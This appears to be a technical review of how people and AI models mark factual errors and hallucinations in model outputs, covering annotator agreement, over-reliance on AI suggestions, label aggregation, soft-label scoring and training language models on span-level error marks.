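The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, its accuracy was only 60.5%, while the crowdworkers' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences alone gives

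87.7% + (280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%

The gain is small because people decided only 15% of the cases. It may be even smaller on new text, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the crowdworkers could see the search results and quotations the AI had found. Practice may explain part of this rise, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, crowdworkers with more practice and no AI help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

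### When annotators trust the AI too much

Jain and colleagues also compared different kinds of AI help. Separate groups judged the 280 uncertain sentences, each seeing different parts of the AI's output along with warnings that the AI could be wrong. The table shows how often individuals were right.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
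| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. People who saw the AI's verdict followed it too often, and when it was wrong they did much worse than people with no help. Seeing only quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because they still had to reach their own conclusion.

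A bonus for accurate work didn't reduce this over-reliance. With practice, individuals working alone improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences by the later round. By then, the quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. Developers may therefore need to retest an assistant as their annotators improve.

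Zouhar and colleagues found less over-reliance. They corrupted some translations and didn't have the AI mark the damage. Translators with AI help marked 71% of the corrupted passages, compared with 56% for those without. After seeing the AI miss such a passage, they accepted 73% of its marks in the next document, down from 84% in the one before. But one corrupted sentence about postponing a meeting ended with "squirrels are never", which is much easier to notice than a wrong date.

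The effort needed to reject an AI system's label also affects how well people check it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had assigned to tables of emissions data. When they had to supply the right answer for each label they rejected, they accepted more wrong labels but also rejected fewer correct ones. People with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong labels.

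AI suggestions can also make labels unreliable for evaluating the AI. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label the themes in recorded community conversations. Those who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, and they worked no faster than people without suggestions. Scoring the model against the resulting labels significantly raised its measured performance, although the model had not changed. The effect may be weaker for plain factual errors, such as wrong dates, because they leave less room for interpretation than themes do.

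One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the model's answer, as *WhoSaidIt* did. This keeps an independent human label for measuring agreement and still lets people use the model's answer to find what they overlooked, but it saves no work on the first reading. The kind of tool may matter less than the order in which people use it. In the rewriting experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the choice between Google and GPT-4o made no measurable difference.

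### Planting errors instead of looking for them

Researchers can avoid searching for errors by starting with correct text and inserting errors themselves. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built 74,285 training and test examples this way, planting errors in half of them. The examples cover computer code, the output of programming tools, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia.

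They began with an answer they took to be correct, such as the real fix for a software bug. A language model then proposed one or two small replacements, and a program made the changes and recorded where each one started and ended. If the model replaced a real command with an invented one, "set_active_device", only that name counted as an error. The program rejected a proposal if it changed too much of the answer or if the "invented" name already appeared in the evidence. Roughly half the proposals for code passed these checks.

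This removes most disagreements about boundaries, but an edit can include some correct text even though its position is exact. The researchers therefore reviewed 2,038 code examples with the help of another model, shortened 235 of the marked spans, and dropped 23 spans that weren't valid errors.

Errors can also go unmarked because a language model wrote most of the "correct" answers for everything except code, and their labels were checked only automatically. Any mistake the model made in those answers would count as correct text.

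Planted errors are also less varied than natural ones. A small replacement can produce a wrong date or an invented name, but is less likely to produce an error like the ultrasound one in *RAGTruth*, where a model joined two true facts into a false statement. And planted errors don't show how often models make mistakes.

A detector trained on planted errors may learn patterns specific to the model that planted them. The best detector that Kovács and colleagues trained scored a span F1 of 0.60 on code. Two much larger models without such training scored at most 0.22, often because they flagged correct new code as unsupported. But the training and test examples came from the same process, which gave the smaller detector an advantage it might not have on real mistakes.

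The same detector scored 0.82 on planted errors in the Wikipedia examples and 0.57 on *RAGTruth*, where people had marked errors that models made on their own. Natural errors may be harder to find, or the human marks may be less consistent. The two scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

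## When annotators disagree, is one of them wrong?

Often one annotator is wrong, but some passages have no single correct label, and counting votes doesn't show which ones. If one annotator marks "1899" as the wrong year for the opening of the Eiffel Tower and another leaves it unmarked, the second has missed an error. But two careful people could disagree about whether it is misleading to say the new tower was "hated", because artists protested against it while crowds paid to climb it. Researchers disagree about how common such cases are and how to handle them.

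### Disagreement as something to remove

The traditional view is that every text has a correct label, so when annotators disagree, either an annotator made a mistake or the guidelines were unclear. The remedy is then to improve the guidelines, retrain the annotators and have someone settle any remaining disputes.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of this approach that doesn't depend on a single truth. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set out one belief, such as what counts as hate speech, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. A social media company needs labels that follow its content policy, so any disagreement points to a misapplied rule or a gap in the rules. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask people for their opinions, as in a survey, and expect them to differ.

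Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.20 in the group asked whether they personally found each post hateful, 0.15 in the group given a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. Such guidelines can therefore remove most disagreement even on a contested question, but the experiment doesn't show whether the resulting labels match what readers find hateful.

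Some of the disagreement in Mu-SHROOM also seems to come from the guidelines. Liu and Chen (2025), in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, object that the organisers defined a hallucination partly as an answer that is "more specific than it should be". Each annotator must then decide how specific an answer should be. In an answer that names a particular Olympic Games, one person might mark "Beijing, China" as superfluous and another might not.

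### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject the idea that each text has one correct interpretation. They asked crowdworkers how two terms in a medical sentence were related. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Another sentence said that when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. People disagreed about this one, because a reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus but the sentence doesn't say so. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement can reveal which sentences are unclear, and that detailed guidelines hide this by forcing people to choose answers they may not believe.

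Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a cautionary example about researchers who classified violence on television. The researchers worked hard to get high agreement, and their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both be right. Plank thinks a single label makes sense for a question like "What is the capital of Italy?" but not for many questions about toxicity or indirect meaning.

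On this view, some labels are still invalid. Plank distinguishes variation from slips of attention, and Aroyo and Welty discard workers who regularly disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. But agreement can be misleading too. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) argue that some consensus comes from the way crowdworkers are paid, since workers report that they can lose their payment if they depart from a client's instructions.

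### How much of the disagreement is error?

SHROOM, the English-only competition that preceded Mu-SHROOM, seems at first to support the second position. Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, had five people judge whether each of 4,000 model outputs contained only information supported by a reference text. The votes split three to two on about 30% of the outputs. In one case, the answer depended on whether "cigarette" means anything rolled up and smoked or only tobacco. The organisers reviewed 200 votes and found a plausible reason for every one.

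But votes would often split even if every output had one correct label. If each annotator is independently wrong with probability e, five annotators split three to two on a share of outputs equal to

10 × e² × (1 − e)²

If annotators erred 23% of the time, as the trained annotators did in the study by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, they would split three to two on 31% of outputs, almost exactly the share in SHROOM.

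More votes would help separate the two explanations. If people are wrong 23% of the time about a clear case, the majority's share will settle at around 77%, while votes on an ambiguous case will stay close to an even split. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that five votes are too few to tell. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied a related task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. Plank notes that they found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data.

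Another approach is to re-examine doubtful labels, as Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) did in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They took 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each paired with a document that might support it. They used AI models to find cases where a well-reasoned verdict contradicted the human label, then checked 344 of these themselves. The original label was wrong in 117 cases, the statement was ambiguous in 159, and the AI model was wrong in 68. Excluding the AI models' errors, 42% of the cases were labeling mistakes and 58% were ambiguous, so both positions have some support.

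One ambiguous statement depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Others depended on incomplete documents, vague wording or rounding. The inspectors initially agreed on only 52.4% of cases, and one inspector's doubt was enough to make a case ambiguous, so some of the 159 ambiguous cases may be oversights. Across the whole sample, about 16% of labels were wrong or ambiguous. This isn't an estimate for the original benchmarks, because the researchers had already filtered out many unclear statements and didn't inspect labels that the AI models accepted.

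These labels also affected which detectors looked best. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth out of nine after the researchers corrected the mistakes and removed the ambiguous cases.

### Letting annotators check themselves

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, looked for errors without assuming the majority was right. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation for it.

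By this test, 188 of the 500 sentence pairs (37.6%) had at least one wrong label. Even without those labels, some pairs still had more than one label. The average number of different labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, and alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. The researchers had chosen pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed, so both errors and variation are probably less common in ordinary text. Some annotators may also have changed their minds because a colleague's explanation was persuasive, which doesn't prove their first answer was wrong.

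Whether errors seem to come from the texts or the annotators depends on how an error is defined. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same data with a statistical model. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, error rates varied more between texts than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When an error meant a label that the annotator later rejected, the rates varied far more between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 for texts). There were only four annotators, so one unusually careless or self-critical person could account for much of the variation between them.

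The same question arises for the preference data used to train reward models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which people disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure annotation errors.

### Giving borderline cases their own label

Researchers can also add categories for disputed passages. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, studied 660 summaries, chosen mostly because automatic detectors disagreed about them. Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, and they used three labels for the passages they marked:

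- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that contradicts the source, or adds something that is neither supported nor true.
- **Benign:** a clear hallucination that readers would accept because it is true or reasonable.
- **Questionable:** a passage that some people would call a hallucination and others would not.

Annotators first worked alone, and agreement was sometimes as low as zero. They then discussed their differences, with instructions to keep their original judgments if they were confident, and agreement rose sharply. This suggests that many early differences came from oversights, although some people may have just gone along with the others.

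Even after discussion, annotators agreed less when borderline cases were included. Alpha was 0.75 for summaries that were either clean or clearly wrong, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category and benign cases counted as clean. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that borderline hallucinations are subjective, but the evidence is weak because leaving out the hardest cases would raise agreement in almost any dataset.

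The extra labels are still useful because they show how much a hallucination rate depends on borderline cases. GPT-4o's rate was 39% counting only unwanted hallucinations, 52% with questionable ones added and 66% with benign ones as well. It had the lowest rate of the ten models on the first two counts, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had a lower rate on the third.

### Combining several people's marks

Most detectors and training methods need one set of labels, so developers have to combine the annotators' marks. Suppose four annotators look for false, misleading and toxic words in the sentence "The hated tower opened in 1899 and only idiots visit it".

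| Annotator | Words marked |
|---|---|
| A | hated; 1899; idiots |
| B | in 1899; only idiots visit it |
| C | 1899 |
| D | hated; opened in 1899; idiots |

The rule for combining these marks determines which words survive:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Union (anyone marked it) | hated; opened in 1899; only idiots visit it |
| At least half | hated; in 1899; idiots |
| Majority (more than half) | 1899; idiots |
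| Unanimity | 1899 |
| Adjudication | the reviewer decides, perhaps: hated; 1899; idiots |
| Soft labels | 1899: 1.00; idiots: 0.75; hated, in: 0.50; opened, only, visit, it: 0.25; other words: 0 |

Small differences in the rule can change which words stay marked. Mu-SHROOM keeps a word only if more than half of the annotators marked it, which would remove "hated" here because only two of the four did. Requiring all annotators to agree removes far more, as it did with the highlighted text in the rewriting study.

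The majority can also be wrong, especially when errors are hard to find. The table shows what would happen if four people worked independently and were as accurate as the first-pass medical annotators studied by Cecil and Freedman, who found 21% of the errors. It also shows what would happen if they each found 79%.

| Rule | Errors kept if each person finds 21% | Errors kept if each person finds 79% | Correct sections wrongly marked |
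|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 21% | 79% | 2% |
| Union | 61% | 99.8% | 8% |
| Majority (three of four) | 3% | 80% | under 0.01% |
| Unanimity | 0.2% | 39% | under 0.01% |

If each person misses most errors, a majority vote discards nearly everything they find, and a single annotator would do better. It makes more sense to have someone review every passage that anyone marked. This review, called adjudication, can also show whether an annotator overlooked something, chose the wrong label or held a different opinion. But the result depends on the reviewers, who may disagree with each other too, as the medical experts did.

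### How soft labels are scored

With hard labels, a detector can lose points for guessing wrong on outputs that closely divided the annotators. The best systems in SHROOM were wrong on 15% to 19% of outputs. A system that got every clear case right and guessed at random on the 30% where annotators split three to two would be wrong on about 15%.

Soft labels also let researchers compare a detector's probability for each character with the share of annotators who marked it. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is high if the detector gives higher probabilities to the characters that more people marked. The correlation depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a detector whose probabilities were all one tenth of the soft labels would still score perfectly. The organisers ranked systems mainly by IoU with the majority's marks and used the correlation to break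 ties.

Other measures take account of the size of the probabilities. If a share p of annotators marked a word and the detector gives it probability q, then

Manhattan distance = 2 × |p − q|

cross-entropy = −p × ln q − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the cross-entropy minus the lowest value it could have for that p. Lower scores are better on all three measures.

| Word | Annotators' share | Detector's probability | Manhattan distance | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
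|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| hated | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| hated | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.51 |

The second row is a perfect match, but its cross-entropy is still 0.69 because the annotators were divided. Cross-entropy scores from datasets with different amounts of disagreement are therefore not directly comparable.

Plank lists another measure, which checks whether a detector is uncertain about the same items that divide people. It can't be used alone, because a detector that reversed all its probabilities would get the same score.

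Soft labels are also imprecise with so few annotators. If the public were evenly split over "hated", four randomly chosen people would divide two to two only 37.5% of the time. Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 workers per sentence before the spread of answers stabilized. Soft labels also don't distinguish missed errors from differences of opinion. A dangerous dosage error that only one of four people notices gets 0.25, the same as "opened" in the example, and a detector that correctly assigns the error a high probability loses points.

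### A wrong date, a misleading emphasis and an insult

When annotators disagree about a wrong date, the more plausible view is nearly always that one of them is mistaken. Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement about directly observable facts as noise, and an annotator who accepts "1899" has made a mistake if the source gives 1889. People may still mark different amounts of text, as in Liu and Chen's example of "silver" and "a silver medal", but a clearer rule can settle that. There are a few exceptions, such as whether "1,000" is an acceptable version of "1000.3".

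Neither position fully accounts for disagreements about misleading emphasis. Some annotators might change their minds about "hated" if they saw evidence about the tower's early visitors, and annotators would catch some slips by rechecking their own marks. But people who know the same facts could still disagree about what impression the word gives. A soft label or a "questionable" category would preserve that disagreement, which a majority vote would hide.

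Whether an annotator can be wrong about an insult depends on what the labels are for. A company that bans insults can define them and treat labels that don't fit its definition as mistakes. Researchers who want to know how readers react to "idiots" need a range of opinions, including from people with different identities and beliefs, since these affect toxicity ratings. Röttger and colleagues warn that projects that don't choose between these aims end up with labels that neither follow one standard nor represent the range of opinion.

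## What happened when models were trained on human-marked errors?

Training on human-marked errors has made models more accurate, even when annotators marked quite different spans. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the location of the errors, because in two of the experiments a cruder use of the same annotations worked almost as well.

### How Fine-Grained RLHF turned marks into rewards

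Wu and colleagues, who called their method Fine-Grained RLHF, first trained T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 human-written answers to ambiguous factual questions. Each question came with Wikipedia passages. The model then answered another 3,353 questions, and 15 workers marked the errors in one answer to each question.

Workers could label a span irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages or impossible to verify from them. They had to keep each span as short as possible and give it only one label. The researchers grouped the first three labels as "irrelevance" and the other two as factual errors. Workers also marked what was missing from the answer and wrote a corrected version.

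Two workers marked the same 300 answers. They agreed poorly on exactly where each marked passage began and ended, but they agreed on 83% of sub-sentences when judging irrelevance, 92% of sentences when judging factual errors, and 85% of answers when judging completeness. (A sub-sentence ends at a comma, a semicolon or the end of the sentence.) Wu and colleagues therefore gave rewards by sub-sentence, sentence and answer, respectively. A unit counted as faulty if any mark overlapped it, so marking "1899" or "opened in 1899" produced the same label.

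They trained one reward model for each category. The models for irrelevance and factual errors gave +1 to a unit they judged clean and −1 to one they judged faulty, while the completeness model gave the whole answer a score. During training, the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) was

reward = Σ (weight × score of each unit that ends at this token) − β × ln(P ÷ P₀)

The sum covers all three reward models, with weights of 0.3 for irrelevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. P is the probability the model now gives the token, and P₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The last term penalizes drift from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

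For the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, and Lyon has fine restaurants," accurate reward models would give the first sub-sentence +0.3 for relevance and the second −0.3. They would also give the whole sentence −0.5 for the wrong date. That penalty is applied at the final token, after "restaurants", so the training algorithm still has to infer which earlier words caused it.

### What 83% and 92% mean after correcting for chance

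Wu and colleagues report raw agreement, which can be roughly converted to kappa using the counts of faulty and clean units in their training data. The irrelevance model's data had 7,379 faulty sub-sentences and 8,059 clean ones, and the factual model's had 1,600 faulty sentences and 3,411 clean ones. If both workers marked 32% of sentences as factually wrong, as in the training data, chance agreement would be 0.32² + 0.68², or about 0.57. Raw agreement on facts was 0.92, so kappa would be (0.92 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57), or about 0.82.

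| Judgement | Raw agreement | Share judged faulty | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, per sub-sentence | 83% | 48% | 0.66 |
| Factual error, per sentence | 92% | 32% | 0.82 |
| Incompleteness, per answer | 85% | 75% | 0.60 |

These are estimates because the error rates come from answers other than the 300 that two workers marked. The researchers also dropped irrelevance marks under five words before counting, and they left out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance when training the factual model. If the 92% includes those sentences, factual errors were rarer than the table assumes. At a factual error rate of 20%, kappa would be 0.75. The irrelevance figure depends less on the assumed rate, and would still be 0.65 at a rate of 60%.

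Agreement was higher on facts than on irrelevance, the reverse of the order in Scarecrow, whose workers had no passages to check.

### The reward models did worse than a second worker

The reward model for irrelevance matched the human label on 69.6% of sub-sentences, and the one for factual errors matched it on 77.8% of sentences. A second worker matched the first 83% of the time for irrelevance and 92% for factual errors. The models' and workers' figures are roughly comparable because each human label came from one worker. Converted in the same way, the models' match rates would give kappas of about 0.39 and 0.49.

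Annotator noise was probably not the only limit on the reward models. If it had been, they should have come closer to the second worker. They were small models trained on fewer than 3,000 annotated answers, and noise in those answers may have made learning harder. But when the researchers reviewed 20 of the factual model's mistakes, they found that it often failed when an answer paraphrased a passage instead of copying from it.

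The same workers also judged which of two whole answers was better. A reward model trained on 14,981 of these preferences predicted the preferred answer 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The completeness model, which also compared pairs, reached 70.9%. That gap exaggerates the advantage of detailed feedback, because a program built the completeness pairs from the workers' corrected answers using a consistent rule, which is easier to learn than several people's overall preferences.

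A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the same data for different lengths of time, which gave accuracies of 64% to 77% for facts. The best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy. But other reward models, not people, scored the language models, and the one for facts was only 77.8% accurate. The experiment also didn't vary the quality of the human labels, so it doesn't support less careful annotation.

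### What people thought of the trained models

Wu and colleagues had the same workers mark errors in answers to 200 new questions. The model trained with fine-grained rewards made fewer factual errors than both the starting model and a model trained on whole-answer preferences. It also made fewer than a model trained on human-written answers to all the training questions, although such answers take about 15 minutes each to write and marking errors took about six.

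Workers also judged its answers more complete than the preference-trained model's on 19.5% of questions and less complete on 9.5%. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. The overall ratings were much closer, with its answers judged better on 30.5% of questions, worse on 24.5% and tied on 45%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost three times in ten.

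Training hardly reduced irrelevance compared with the starting model. The researchers' other tests suggest that this was because the rewards conflicted, rather than because the labels were noisy, although workers did agree less on this category. When the researchers removed the factual reward, the share of sub-sentences that the irrelevance model classed as clean rose from 52% to 72%. The language model answered more directly but stopped drawing on the passages, which caused many hallucinations. When they removed the irrelevance reward instead, answers grew from about 102 to 179 tokens, with long stretches copied from the passages. The model could evidently learn from the irrelevance labels, and how much it learned depended on the weights given to the rewards.

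The people who judged the answers in the human evaluation had also supplied the training marks, a weakness that more questions wouldn't fix. If these people habitually overlooked a certain kind of error, the reward models would not have learned to penalise it, and the same people would have missed it in the evaluation too.

### The toxicity reward used no human marks on spans

In the same study's toxicity experiment, the reward came from Perspective, the automatic classifier, which scored the text after each sentence:

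reward for a sentence = score before the sentence − score after it

If a sentence raised the toxicity score from 0.1 to 0.7, its reward was −0.6. The sum of these rewards over a text depends only on the first and last scores, so a single reward at the end would give the same total apart from a constant. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the benefit of placing the reward near the offending sentence.

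That benefit was large. The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt from GPT-2 and recorded the highest toxicity score. These highest scores averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per text, and 0.081 after training with one reward per sentence. However, the test scores also came from Perspective, so they show that the model learned to lower Perspective's score but not whether human marks on toxic words would work as a training signal.

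### Learning from marked translations

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, had already trained a translation model on human error marks. Ten students, most of them training as translators or interpreters, marked the wrong words in some German translations of TED talks and corrected other translations. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it.

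Students agreed poorly on the marks, with an alpha of 0.20, compared with 0.54 for the corrections. Both figures are based only on the share of words each student marked or changed in a sentence, so two students could match perfectly while marking different words. When the same student marked the same sentences twice, the alpha was just 0.52.

Even so, the marks improved the translation model. The researchers gave each unmarked token a weight of +0.5 and each marked one −0.5, then adjusted the model to maximise

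Σ weight × ln(probability of the token)

which makes unmarked words more likely and marked words less so. The table gives the translation edit rate, a measure of how much editing would turn the output into a human translation. Lower is better.

| Training data | Edit rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 58.6 |
| 1,042 marked sentences | 57.4 |
| The same marks, reduced to one score per sentence | 57.6 |
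| Random marks | 58.1 |
| 1,035 corrected sentences | 57.4 |
| One fifth of the corrected sentences | 57.9 |

Training on marked errors improved the models as much as training on corrections, and marking took far less work. When the researchers kept only as many corrections as students could make in the time the marking took, training on the marks improved the models more.

But the exact position of the marks contributed little. Reducing them to one score per sentence lost only 0.2 of the 1.2-point gain, and even random marks produced a gain of 0.5 points. This may be why such inconsistent marks were useful, since two students who disagree about which words are wrong can still agree that a sentence is bad. Human raters also found only a modest improvement. When the two models' translations differed, three bilingual raters preferred the mark-trained model's version 43% of the time and the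 original model's 36%.

Position mattered more in a larger experiment at Google. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used professional translators' marks on about 59,000 machine translations. Their method allows for marks that cover too much text. For each marked span, the model's penalty during training is

penalty = −w × ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the whole span and w is 5 for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. Since p is the product of the probabilities of the span's tokens, the model can reduce the penalty by making just one of them unlikely. If an annotator marks "opened in 1899", the model can learn to avoid "1899" and leave "opened in" alone.

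The researchers scored the results with MetricX, an automatic measure on which lower is better. For English to German, the starting model scored 4.20. Training on all the translations without the marks lowered this to 3.57, and using the marks lowered it to 2.94. Preference training on whole translations, ranked by their total error scores, lowered it only to 3.79.

About 60% of the gain from the marks came from ignoring everything after the first error, because the model should never have reached that point. This rule requires knowing only where the first error begins. It did not improve Chinese-to-English translation, where the marks helped less overall (from 4.25 to 4.09) and preference training did about as well.

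MetricX's developers had trained it on the same translators' marks, so its scores could be biased towards a model also trained on them. COMET, another automatic measure trained without those marks, also showed an improvement in both language pairs.

### Corrected segments and disliked spans

Annotators can also supply the right text along with the location of the error. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had people correct about 1,400 descriptions and answers that a model had written about images. On average, people changed 2.65 segments in each, often because the model had described an object that wasn't there. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the corrected version, using this score for each version:

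score = (Σ ln p for unchanged tokens + 5 × Σ ln p for corrected tokens) ÷ (unchanged tokens + 5 × corrected tokens)

Here p is the probability of each token, and the factor of 5 makes the corrected words count for more.

After training, the share of answers with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a reduction of about 26%. The paper's headline result, a 34.8% reduction in hallucinations, covers only wrong objects, which fell from 33.6% of answers to 21.9%.

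Some of that improvement came from ordinary training on human-labelled questions about images, which was also part of the method and lowered the rate to 65.1% by itself. The extra weight on corrected segments added very little. Without it the rate was 57.5%, a difference of about three answers in a test of 146. Most of the benefit of the human work seems to have come from pairs of answers that differed only where an error had been corrected.

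CH-Wang and colleagues used a similar idea but had the model write the corrections. Their annotators agreed negligibly on exact spans and moderately (a kappa of 0.47) on which of two answers was better. The model trained on step-by-step rewrites of disliked spans still beat the one trained on preferences by 169 Elo points, which means it should win about 73% of direct comparisons. A developer who chose the training signal by annotator agreement would therefore have picked the less effective one.

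The margin is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 247 points, because it is based on only 263 human judgements across seven models. The experiment also had no control in which the model rewrote randomly chosen spans. Some of the improvement might have come from rewriting of any kind, or from the reasons annotators gave, rather than from their choice of spans.

### Using the marks to choose between answers

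Developers can use marks without changing the language model. They train a detector on the marks, generate several answers and show the user the one with the fewest flagged errors. Niu and colleagues tried this with a detector trained on RAGTruth. Choosing at random between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4 gave a hallucination rate of 9.8%, and choosing the answer with fewer flagged spans gave 5.6%. The detector was useful even though its span F1 was only 0.53, because picking the better of two answers doesn't require finding the right boundaries of each error.

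*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) used 16,000 detailed annotations of image descriptions to compare selecting among several answers with training the model directly on the annotations. Selection cut the hallucination rate by 55%, and direct training cut it by 41%. But selection takes more computation in use, because the system has to write several answers to every question.

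### Who supplies the labels now

Since 2025, researchers have developed many ways to reward or penalise small pieces of text for factual accuracy. They still train some systems on human marks, but now often use labels from AI models.

In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a detector rather than a chatbot, but they still rely on human marks. They reward the detector for how closely its spans match the human-marked spans in RAGTruth, measured by character-level F1. Marking extra words therefore lowers the reward, even when the detector has found the error. If the annotator marked "1899", a detector that marks "in 1899" gets 0.73, and one that marks "opened in 1899" gets 0.44.

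When the detector scores below 0.6, a larger model may give it a hint and another try. Above 0.6 the retries stop, partly so that the detector doesn't learn the noise in the annotations. In the Eiffel Tower example, the detector that marked "in 1899" would pass, and the one that marked "opened in 1899" could have to try again.

The finished detector reached an F1 of 0.63 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.59 before this stage of training and 0.43 for GPT-5. GPT-5 found more of the marked text than the detector did (71% against 60%), but only 31% of what it flagged matched a human mark. Some of the unmatched flags may have been errors that the annotators missed, as happened with GPT-5 in the medical data. The detector was also trained on 15,090 examples of how these annotators mark text, so its lead comes partly from learning their habits.

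People also supplied the labels for the programming assistants in *The Verification Horizon*. Each span covers the response to a whole request, so the labelers had no finer boundaries to disagree about.

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces human annotators with a language model that picks out each factual claim in an answer, checks it against the source and finds the wrong words. In one test on financial questions, 2.8% of an answer's tokens were hallucinated on average, so a penalty on the whole answer would fall on about 35 other tokens for every wrong one.

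If only wrong tokens are penalised, a model can avoid penalties by writing less. A fixed reward for every supported token would encourage padding. Li and colleagues therefore make the rewards and penalties in each answer cancel out. Each wrong token gets −1, and the supported tokens equally split a reward that matches the total penalty. In an answer with 3 wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets 0.05. Averaged over six tests, this method made answers 3.1 points more faithful to their sources than the best competing method did.

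Other projects apply AI labels to different units of text. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) automatically checks each sentence of a model's reasoning. It penalizes a sentence that contradicts the evidence even if the final answer is right, and credits a supported sentence even if the answer is wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used commercial AI models to label a small set of sentences from image descriptions, then trained a detector on them. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) doesn't use spans. One model writes answers that are automatically labeled as hallucinated, and the detector is rewarded for a correct yes-or-no judgment about hallucination.

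In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), people only rated the quality of finished labels from 1 to 5, with help from an AI model. The paper's detector marks individual tokens. Its developers built it to find errors, but it could also supply rewards for training.

| Work | What it trains | Unit of the label | Who labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | language model | disliked span | people |
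| Dong and colleagues | detector | characters | people |
| *The Verification Horizon* | programming assistant | response to one request | people |
| Li and colleagues | language model | token | AI model |
| *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* | language model | sentence | automatic check |
| *Hallucination Self-Play* | detector | whole answer | automatic rule |
| *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* | detector | token | automatic, with quality ratings by people |

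AI can label errors in every answer a model writes during training, which would be too expensive to do with people. But AI labels can differ greatly from human marks. When Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, mark errors in their translation model's output, its marks matched those of professional translators with a character F1 of 0.19. Agreement between two professionals marking from scratch was also low, but clearly higher, at 0.31 to 0.35 in the re-annotation study by Riley and colleagues.

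## What does a level of agreement imply for the training signal?

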